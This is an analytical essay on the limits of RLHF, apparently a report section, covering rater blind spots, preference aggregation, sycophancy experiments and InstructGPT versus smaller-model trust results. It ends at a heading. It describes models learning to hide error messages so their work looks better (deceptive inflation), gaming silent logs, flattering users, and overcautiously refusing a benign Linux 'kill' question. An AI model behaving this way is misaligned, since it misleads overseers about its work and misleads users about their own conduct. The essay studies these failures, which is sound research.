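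Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of medical answers, each with a fluent answer and a plain one. In 99 pairs both answers are accurate, and the raters pick the fluent one 79 times and the plain one 20 times. In the last pair, the fluent answer recommends ten times the right dose and the rater picks the plain one, so fluent answers win 79 of the 100 comparisons. If the reward model can detect fluency but not a wrong dose, its loss is lowest when it scores fluent answers about 1.32 points higher than plain ones, which is ln(79/21). If the rater had missed the overdose, fluent answers would have won 80 times and the gap would be 1.39. Catching the overdose therefore reduces the gap by about 0.06 points, the same reduction as if a rater had instead switched to the plain answer in one of the accurate pairs because of its style.

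The raters' actual preferences might differ greatly in strength. If better style is worth 1 unit and avoiding an overdose is worth 100, then over 100 comparisons, always giving the fluent answer gains 79 units, loses 20 on style and loses 100 on a single overdose. The policy wins 79 of the comparisons but has a net loss of 41 units.

A reward model that could detect wrong doses might do better, because it could lower its loss on the last pair by scoring such answers lower, but it would have only one comparison to learn from. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently raters choose, and that consistency also depends on how easy a flaw is to see. If every rater rejects a typo and only half of them notice an overdose, the typo gets the larger penalty.

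*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a similar example. An evaluator always values one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 when they recognise its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, even though the evaluator values the second at 4 on average. Comparisons favour whatever usually does better, so they can miss rare benefits and rare disasters.

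Developers can ask raters to do more than pick the better answer. Scores on a scale would record how much better one answer is, but Casper and colleagues note that people calibrate such scores poorly, disagree more and have to think harder. Corrections can show what was wrong, but they take more effort and skill.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also lack the information they need. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because the raters could not tell the difference.

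Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this kind of failure. In their model, the rater sees only part of a system's work, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the rest and, of two attempts, prefers the one with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns only how good the work looks. People who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it consulted are in a similar position.

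One example is a system that has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics processors. The driver alone is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one to −4. The system can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5 because the rater would prefer to know about it.

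Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the system never tried (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5), and so values the attempt at −2. A visible error message would have earned −4. The averages are then:

| What the system does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
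| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF trains the system to hide errors because hiding them looks better to the rater, even though logging them is the best choice. Open logging would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They define a system's overestimation error as the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, counting zero whenever it does not. Underestimation error is the same in the other direction. It follows that

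apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

A system shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best behaviour. In the example, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

The second failure, overjustification, occurs when a system gives up true value to reduce the underestimation error. For example, a system has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the log normally stays silent if the installation succeeds. The system can switch on a long log that proves success, but the rater would rather not read it. If skipping the task is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long log 4 and a failure −1. When half of installations succeed, installing quietly is worth 2 on average and installing with the long log 1.5. But a rater who thinks a silent log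 has only a 10% chance of meaning success, and otherwise means the task was skipped, values it at 0.5. Installing quietly then looks worth −0.25 on average, so RLHF selects the long log.

A more trusting rater would not fix this. Once the rater puts the chance above 30%, RLHF selects a system that skips the installation and gets credit for a silent log. No level of trust in between leads RLHF to select a system that performs the quiet installation.

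Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the rater sees, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF and the true objective favour different behaviour. The behaviour RLHF favours then has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best behaviour, so by the equation above it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, because the problem is in the comparisons rather than the reward model.

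To find out whether training could allow for what the rater cannot see, Lang and colleagues considered an algorithm that knows exactly what the rater believes. The comparisons then contain enough information to recover the true values in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two values. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing messages fits the data as well as the true one. The corrected algorithm found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, and the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

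These examples are tiny and use an idealised rater. They show what RLHF rewards rather than how often language models hide errors. Real raters are less consistent than the theory assumes, but Lang and colleagues expect this inconsistency to cause problems at least as bad.

### Which problems belong to the method

Casper and colleagues tried to separate the problems with RLHF that better practice could solve from those that would require a different method. They labelled 13 "tractable" and 10 "fundamental". The table lists some of the problems most relevant to this argument.

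| Problem | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks help |
| Raters see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the model observed |
| Reward models are hard to evaluate | Tractable | Developers can pay for thorough evaluations |
| Raters judge difficult tasks badly | Fundamental | Human intelligence has limits |
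| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | People stay fallible, and training exploits their mistakes |
| Detailed feedback costs more | Fundamental | Richer judgements take more effort |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | The problem affects AI alignment in general |

The researchers describe the distinction as soft and several cases as marginal. The last row also shows that a "fundamental" problem need not count against RLHF in particular, since other methods might share it. The problems that people struggle to judge difficult tasks and can be misled are more specific to learning from human approval. Casper and colleagues illustrate the first with a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

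Later work has made at least one tractable problem look harder. Showing raters everything the model observed would remove the failures that Lang and colleagues describe, but a record of thousands of lines takes a long time to read. When developers cannot show everything, the CUDA example suggests that modelling the rater better will not always make up for what the rater doesn't see. AI judges may reduce careless mistakes, but by the rule of thumb Lambert reports, they replace noise with consistent bias.

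The list of fundamental problems has held up better. Its claim that people can be misled rested on argument, and Wen and colleagues have since supported it with an experiment. The list also says that a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reports that current methods often learn what correlates with people's judgements instead of what causes them. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid the limits of human judgement by having a program check the result. This fits Casper and colleagues' definition of a fundamental problem, because a method that no longer relies on human judgement is no longer RLHF.

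### When a rising score looks like progress

Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the problem lies in the connections between the parts of RLHF. They borrow the term "objective mismatch" from research on systems that learn to predict their surroundings and plan with those predictions, where the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best plans. RLHF has three separate parts: the reward model, the language model trained on its scores, and the tests developers use to judge the result. Each can improve by its own measure without improving the others.

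Reward models typically agree with raters on only about 60% to 75% of held-out comparisons, and the language model may exploit the remaining errors. Tests of the language model may also cover too little of what users do. Lambert and Calandra give the example of a Llama 2 chat model from Meta that refused to explain how to "kill" (the ordinary term for stopping) a Linux process.

Proponents of this view grant that next-token prediction also has a mismatch, because people judge whole answers and the loss scores tokens. But in reinforcement learning, engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, so a rise in a faulty reward is easier to mistake for success than a fall in text-prediction loss.

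Later methods have only partly changed this. Direct preference optimisation trains one network as both language model and reward model, which removes the handover between them. Lambert and Calandra point out that it does not change which comparisons are chosen or how good the tests are. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation results also suggest that doing without a separate reward model can lower quality somewhat. Researchers have combined several reward models to reduce exploitation of any one of them, but Lambert and Calandra describe the improvement as partial.

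The tests remain a weak point. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later because the model validated nearly anything users said. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of his course that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. This case suggests that the connection between the language model and the tests can matter a great deal, although Lambert and Calandra had thought it contributed least to the mismatch.

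### A better proxy is still a proxy

Supporters of RLHF can accept most of this. A flawed measure of quality may still be much better than the one it replaces. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the reward model predicted raters' choices in cases where log probability's accuracy had fallen to about chance. Casper and colleagues themselves credit RLHF with reducing reward exploitation compared with hand-written rewards.

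Whether a better proxy makes a model more accurate depends on how raters treat the errors they miss. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time, makes obvious errors 20% of the time and convincing errors 10%. Raters cannot tell convincing errors from correct answers, so the reward model scores both at 0, and it scores obvious errors at −4. With β at 1, the formula for the trained model gives 87% correct answers, 12% convincing errors and less than 1% obvious ones. Accuracy has risen by 17 percentage points, but convincing errors have become slightly more common and now make up nearly all the remaining errors.

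Now suppose convincing errors score 1 point higher than correct answers, perhaps because they sound more certain. The trained model then gives 72% correct answers and 28% convincing errors. Raters would approve nearly every answer, up from 80% before training, but accuracy would rise by only 2 percentage points. If raters preferred the convincing error to the correct answer more than about 75% of the time, training would make the model less accurate.

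Supporters can also point out that as the language model changes, developers can collect comparisons of its new answers and retrain the reward model. Lambert and Calandra report that OpenAI used this kind of cycle in ChatGPT to reduce evasiveness and wordiness, which are faults users can see. New comparisons help when the reward model's scores don't match what raters want.

New ratings help less when the raters are mistaken, because the same kind of rater will probably approve the same convincing errors again. They can even entrench a mistake. Casper and colleagues warn that features scored too high become more common in the answers that raters compare, while those scored too low disappear. Raters then can't choose the better alternative because the model no longer produces it.

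Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, who were among the founders of the method, both published warnings about its limits. These warnings suggest that researchers did not confuse approval with quality, but they don't provide a way to find the errors that raters miss. Finding those errors takes experts with more time, or a check that does not depend on approval. Developers turned to hurried raters because either option was too expensive to use at scale.

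## The case that preference is the wrong standard for trust

Some critics think that even a perfect record of what people prefer would not establish what makes a system trustworthy. They reject the supporters' fourth premise, that what people prefer on reflection is close to what is trustworthy. Experts with unlimited time would catch many of the errors that hurried raters approve, but these critics think that would still not be enough.

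### Preferences as evidence of a standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues give a detailed version of this critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They call a view "preferentist" if it holds that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should therefore satisfy them. They object that people form preferences from values and reasons. Someone who picks the more accurate of two summaries usually does so because a summary should be accurate. The recorded choice leaves out that reason, so it gives little guidance for cases where the same reason would favour a different choice.

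Preferences also change, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. For example, a person might come to want constant reassurance after months with a flattering assistant. A developer could aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, since it deals with ignorance and haste. But if both the old preference and the new one would survive further information, the developer cannot tell from the preferences alone which one the assistant should serve.

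Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards tied to a system's role. A system with a narrow task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. It helps people make hard choices without choosing for them, puts their values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and may refuse to harm others. Users might dislike any of this at the time. The proposal fits the view that trusting a system means relying on it to keep to an openly stated contract, because the role determines what the contract should contain.

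They also concede that RLHF already works partly in this way. A rater who decides which of two answers is more truthful is judging how good each answer is as an example of its kind, not reporting a personal wish. The model learns an approximate standard from these comparisons. On this account, researchers misdescribe RLHF when they call it alignment with human preferences.

The objection to preference as a standard for trust is weak against comparisons in which raters carefully judge accuracy, but much stronger against user feedback, where people may press thumbs up simply because they enjoyed an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. That would be good evidence about what users enjoy, but it would not settle whether the model should write the stories.

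Role standards also have a weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what a good assistant does, and a developer cannot tell from the phrase "good assistant" alone when a model should answer a medical question and when it should refer the user to a doctor.

### What "helpful, honest and harmless" leaves open

Developers already have a standard for the model's role, which is to be "helpful, honest and harmless". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that this standard is too vague to guide training. They point out that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Without a definition, raters may reward whatever they notice most easily. The paper cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too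 short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Comparing two answers is a weak test of harmlessness, because the less harmful one may still be harmful. In Constitutional AI, the AI judge was instructed to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give, but a polite answer can contain dangerous advice. Judges also see answers out of context, while many harms depend on who uses a system and for what.

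Helpfulness can conflict with honesty. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that training for helpfulness makes answers sound more human, and that phrases such as "I'm sorry" imply an emotional life that current models lack. Users may then trust the system as they would a person who apologised to them.

Their objection to honesty as a training goal is less convincing. They argue that a model cannot honestly express uncertainty because it cannot introspect, so "I'm not sure" is only a likely piece of text. But researchers can check a model's calibration without knowing whether it can introspect. The objection is stronger against a model's explanations for refusing a request, because an explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting the actual cause.

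Developers can make vague instructions more precise. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want clearer guidelines, but they also warn that alignment can impose the values of dominant social groups on everyone else. A precise definition of harm could make this worse, because it leaves less room for other interpretations. The researchers would involve users or their representatives in deciding what a model should refuse, and they treat safety as a matter for institutions as well as training.

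### Whose preferences a model learns

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to any broader notion of human values. The labelers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, worked on mostly English prompts and followed the researchers' instructions. To save money, the team had only one person judge most comparisons.

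Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did, so the model had not merely learned the original raters' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues still called for research on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

The agreement rate of about 73% shows little about that disagreement. Two raters chosen at random would agree about 73% of the time if every comparison split raters 84% to 16%, and the disagreement might then be mostly carelessness. They would also agree about 73% of the time if everyone agreed on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, which would suggest that many prompts divide people. Telling these cases apart requires more than one judgement per comparison.

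Recruiting raters from more countries may not be enough either. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that paid raters have an incentive to give the judgements they think their employers want, and that those employers are largely American or at least Western. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that users and the world also change, while training uses a snapshot of preferences from when the data was collected.

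These problems affect some parts of trustworthiness more than others. The correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on a rater's culture, but what counts as offensive, which risks deserve a warning and when a model should refuse depend on it much more.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose that answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B to 60% of raters and 10 points less to the other 40%. On average, A is worse by 3.4 points. But if each rater picks the answer that suits them better, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher. If the model gave both answers equally often before RLHF, it will give A 60% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Stronger optimisation therefore nearly eliminates the answer that the minority needs, even though no rater has made a mistake.

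The example assumes that people choose consistently even when their preference is weak. If each person's choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. B would then win 56% of comparisons, but the reward model would score it only 0.25 points higher than A, when the true average difference is 3.4.

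Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this as a problem of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not see, such as who the rater is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report their main result, which is that pooling comparisons from many people amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. The reason can be seen from the reward-model loss. If raters compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score, the loss is lowest when, for every answer A,

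Σ_B σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ_B w(A, B)

The sums run over all the other answers B, and w(A, B) is the share of raters who pick A over B, so the right-hand side is A's total win rate. Raising an answer's score relative to the others raises every term on the left, so the scores rank answers by total win rate, a method called the Borda count.

As a result, an answer's rank can depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose we add an answer C, and the majority ranks the answers A, B, C while the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each of the others, so its win rates sum to 1.2. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, so its win rates sum to 1.4. The reward model now scores B about 0.3 points above A and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Removing C would put A back in the lead, with no change in how anyone ranks A against B.

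Some newer methods take account of how much raters disagree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that existing methods typically treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates each rater's reliability and gives comparisons more weight when reliable raters agree. It assumes every comparison has a "latent true preference", which raters report with varying accuracy. This is reasonable when disagreement comes from fatigue or lack of expertise. But if a minority consistently disagrees because an answer serves it badly, the method may well classify its members as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to force a single correct answer, but their method still has to choose one preferred answer or discard the comparison as a tie.

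### Trusting an assistant that agrees

Comparisons can also mislead when everyone prefers the same thing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. They first measured how common it was across 11 models, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

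The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the community, then wrote to the other person in the dispute. One of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other, with 801, varied whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written the reply.

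In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the instructions for the two versions of the model. One version treated the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

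The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on scales that run up to 7.

| Participant's judgement | Warm or machine-like reply | Human or AI source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
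| The adviser is capable and reliable | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| The adviser is moral and has integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These effects were all statistically significant. 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The effects on trust were smaller, at 6% to 9% in the live chat and in the experiment that varied the tone of the reply.

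The live chat shows the difference between felt and warranted trust particularly well. Both groups talked to the same underlying model, and the researchers had set each version's attitude before it received any details of the conflict. Neither version was a trustworthy judge of who was right, so greater trustworthiness cannot explain why people trusted the agreeable version more. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often.

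Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but sycophantic replies changed their view of the dispute about as much when they believed an AI system had written them. Telling users they are talking to a machine may therefore make them more sceptical without protecting their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Without one, they cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the right, so the researchers could show that the model changed people's minds but not that it made them less accurate. They also measured intentions after a single session, and their participants may not represent people in other cultures.

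Supporters can reply that participants did not know the model would have endorsed almost anything they had done. Had they known, they might have trusted it less, and their informed preference would then have matched the critics' view. Cheng and colleagues' preprint also suggests that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but the experiments did not test this. The results are strong evidence against using a user's immediate approval as a measure of trustworthiness, but weaker evidence against using preferences formed on reflection.

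### Judging by something other than liking

Developers can ask raters to judge honesty instead of asking which answer they like. Paid raters may also have an advantage over users, because they usually judge answers to someone else's question and have no self-image to protect. In the forum disputes, outsiders had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but participants who imagined being the poster gave higher ratings to the reply that took the poster's side. Cheng and colleagues did not test how ordinary raters would judge the same replies, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

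Developers can also widen the panel of raters or change how they combine the raters' preferences. A larger panel that still used simple majorities would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom a potential harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. Where people disagree sharply, a developer might even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In the 60–40 example, that rule would select answer B. But developers would have to ask raters how strongly they object as well as which answer they prefer, and raters who knew the rule could gain by exaggerating.

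Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see Constitutional AI, which uses written principles, and a later version that draws its principles from the public, as steps towards making the standard explicit. People can read and dispute a written principle, but not a preference encoded in a reward model's parameters. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, for example, disputed the instruction that linked harmlessness to politeness. However, a principle that calls for accurate answers does not help the judge determine which answer is accurate.

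People also have to agree on the principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other, and they would let people use different systems where the choice has little effect on others. Where there is no agreement, they suggest using norms that people would accept. A developer then has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, and the people affected may be unable to correct the prediction.

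## Do models become more trustworthy when raters prefer them?

If approval and trustworthiness go together, a model that raters prefer should also do better on separate tests of truth, harm and privacy. Two research groups tested models before and after feedback training and got nearly opposite results. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the model it started from. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that RLHF made four smaller models less truthful, more willing to agree with stereotypes and more likely to reveal private information. Both studies are now historical, since current models are far more capable, but they report results for each stage of training, which helps to show where the gains and losses came from.

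### What InstructGPT gained

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions and good answers, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" An answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it contains no falsehood. The test therefore also counts answers that are both truthful and informative, so a model cannot do well by answering every question that way. Human graders found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without being instructed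 to be truthful.

The team also used specially trained models to grade the answers and published those scores for each stage of training. These scores showed a larger improvement than the human graders' scores.

| Model (175 billion parameters) | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
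| After RLHF with text prediction mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all of the increase came from answers that gave no information. After RLHF, nearly every truthful answer was also informative. This is some of the study's best evidence that a model can learn something from comparisons that it doesn't learn from imitation.

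The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this instruction, the RLHF model trained without the text-prediction mix gave false answers about 12% of the time instead of 25%. But its truthful and informative answers fell from 75% to 38%, so it gave about three fewer useful answers for every false answer it avoided. The instruction is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least three times as much harm as a useful one does good.

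In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The supervised model did so even less often. RLHF therefore improved on supervised training at avoiding common misconceptions, but not at staying within a given text.

The results for toxic language depended on the prompt. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences to complete and used an automatic tool to score how rude or disrespectful the completions were. When the prompt asked for a respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equal. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful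 ones, and Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. The raters had also rewarded this behaviour, since they put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data.

InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of bias. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as gender, for example whether "he" or "she" completed a car repair. An unbiased model should give both sentences the same probability. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT moved further from that balance. Ouyang and colleagues noted that its choices seemed more certain whether or not they matched a stereotype, so the tests may have partly measured certainty rather than prejudice.

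InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. Yet the model didn't always express doubt when it should have. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

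### The alignment tax

RLHF lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that developers accept in return for better behaviour. This loss also affects trust, because people cannot rely on a model that misreads the document they give it.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

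| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | With text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with figures in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing text prediction into the training restored most of the lost performance on these tests. It worked much less well on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2. In an experiment with the smallest model, even raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual weight did not restore the scores, and the reward fell significantly.

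The repair also made the models less truthful. By the automatic scores, mixing in text prediction reduced the share of truthful and informative answers from 52% to 29% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 57% to 46% for the 6-billion one and from 75% to 69% for the largest. Human graders rated the smallest InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. One plausible explanation is that text prediction made the models more likely to repeat what people commonly write, including their misconceptions.

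Ouyang and colleagues reported that adding text prediction did not change rater preferences much. Those raters were judging answers to customers' prompts, most of which did not invite misconceptions, so they had little opportunity to see the loss of truthfulness. Two models can be about equally popular with raters and still differ considerably in how often they repeat falsehoods.

### The opposite result in smaller models

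Li and colleagues tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They trained each model on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make a model helpful and harmless. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answer from every pair, then trained one copy with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and another with direct preference optimisation. The table shows the average change across the four models and both methods, relative to the models before any of this training.

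| What the researchers measured | Net change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to identify an immoral action | 31% lower (better) | Supervised fine-tuning, then further gains from comparisons |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% higher (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher (worse) | Comparisons |
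| Toxic language | No clear change | Slight rise after supervised fine-tuning, then a fall after comparisons |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decline on stereotypes and truthfulness. It used the likelihood loss to train the models to imitate answers that a language model had written and raters had preferred. Supporters of RLHF could blame imitation for the decline, but the raters' preferences also determined which answers the models imitated, and a preferred answer could still be a poor example.

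The toxicity results show how this can happen. An automatic tool rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the preferred answers learns from the toxic ones among them, while training on the comparisons also teaches it that raters usually prefer the less toxic answer. This fits the small rise in toxicity after supervised fine-tuning and the fall afterwards.

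After training on comparisons, the models revealed private details more often. The researchers gave the models personal details such as phone numbers, told them to keep the details private and then asked for them. Li and colleagues suggested that comparisons about helpfulness had made the models more inclined to comply with the latest request. In their published example, however, the user supplies the phone numbers and asks for one of them back in the same message, so the test measures whether a model follows a restriction more than whether it protects a secret from a stranger. Doing only what people have authorised is still part of trustworthy behaviour.

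Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example had contributed to the changes. They suggested that developers could use these estimates to find and remove harmful examples, but they did not report retraining a model without those examples.

### When a model simply says yes more often

The results on ethics and stereotypes may have the same cause. For the stereotype test, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements, so every "yes" counted against it. For the ethics test, they described 983 morally wrong actions and asked whether each was wrong, so every "no" counted against it.

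Suppose a model says yes to 40% of questions, whatever they are about, and training raises this to 80%. Its agreement with stereotypes would double, while the share of immoral actions it failed to identify as immoral would fall from 60% to 20%. It would appear both more prejudiced and more ethical, although it had learned nothing about prejudice or ethics.

Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%, and the share of immoral actions that the models missed fell from 57% to about 39%. As a rough check, a rise in agreement from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by six. The same increase in the odds on the ethics test would have cut the missed share from 57% to about 18%. A greater tendency to say yes could therefore account for the whole ethics improvement.

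Li and colleagues suggested that sycophancy made the models agree with more stereotypes, but they did not apply the same explanation to the ethics test. Adding acceptable actions to that test would have helped to separate moral judgement from agreement, since a model that answers yes to everything would get those wrong. Without them, the 31% improvement is weak evidence that RLHF made the models better at recognising wrongdoing.

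This problem does not affect the truthfulness test, which did not use yes-or-no questions. But the models had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five, and even before training the smallest model failed to repeat any option about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues did not report how often this happened after training. In their published example, the model gave the number of the correct option followed by a false statement. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty with the format, although all four models got worse.

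### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect truthfulness.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Supervised examples | Answers written by contractors | Model-written answers that raters had preferred |
| Guidance for raters | Detailed instructions that covered truthfulness | Raters mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" themselves |
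| Form of TruthfulQA | The model writes its own answer | The model picks one of four or five options |
| Truthfulness after training | Higher | Lower |

Model size is probably not the main reason. The InstructGPT results include a model with 6 billion parameters, close to the size of Li and colleagues' two largest, and the share of its answers scored automatically as truthful and informative rose from 19% to 46%. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models because earlier research had found that larger models were not inherently more trustworthy, but that research does not show how larger models respond to feedback.

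The form of the test could explain part of the difference. A model that writes its own answer can avoid a falsehood by qualifying its claim or declining to answer, and InstructGPT's raters had rewarded that kind of caution. The multiple-choice version forces the model to pick an option, so it cannot measure any caution the model may have learned from feedback.

The training data seem to matter most. In the InstructGPT study, supervised fine-tuning on answers by screened and trained contractors raised the largest model's truthfulness score. In Li and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning on examples from a language model caused most of the decline. OpenAI's instructions also asked raters to consider truthfulness, though they put helpfulness first. No experiment changed the data, the instructions and the test format one at a time, so this is a judgement about the most likely cause. Both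 results fit the view that feedback improves the qualities raters look for and can recognise, and may harm other qualities.

### Calibration before and after feedback training

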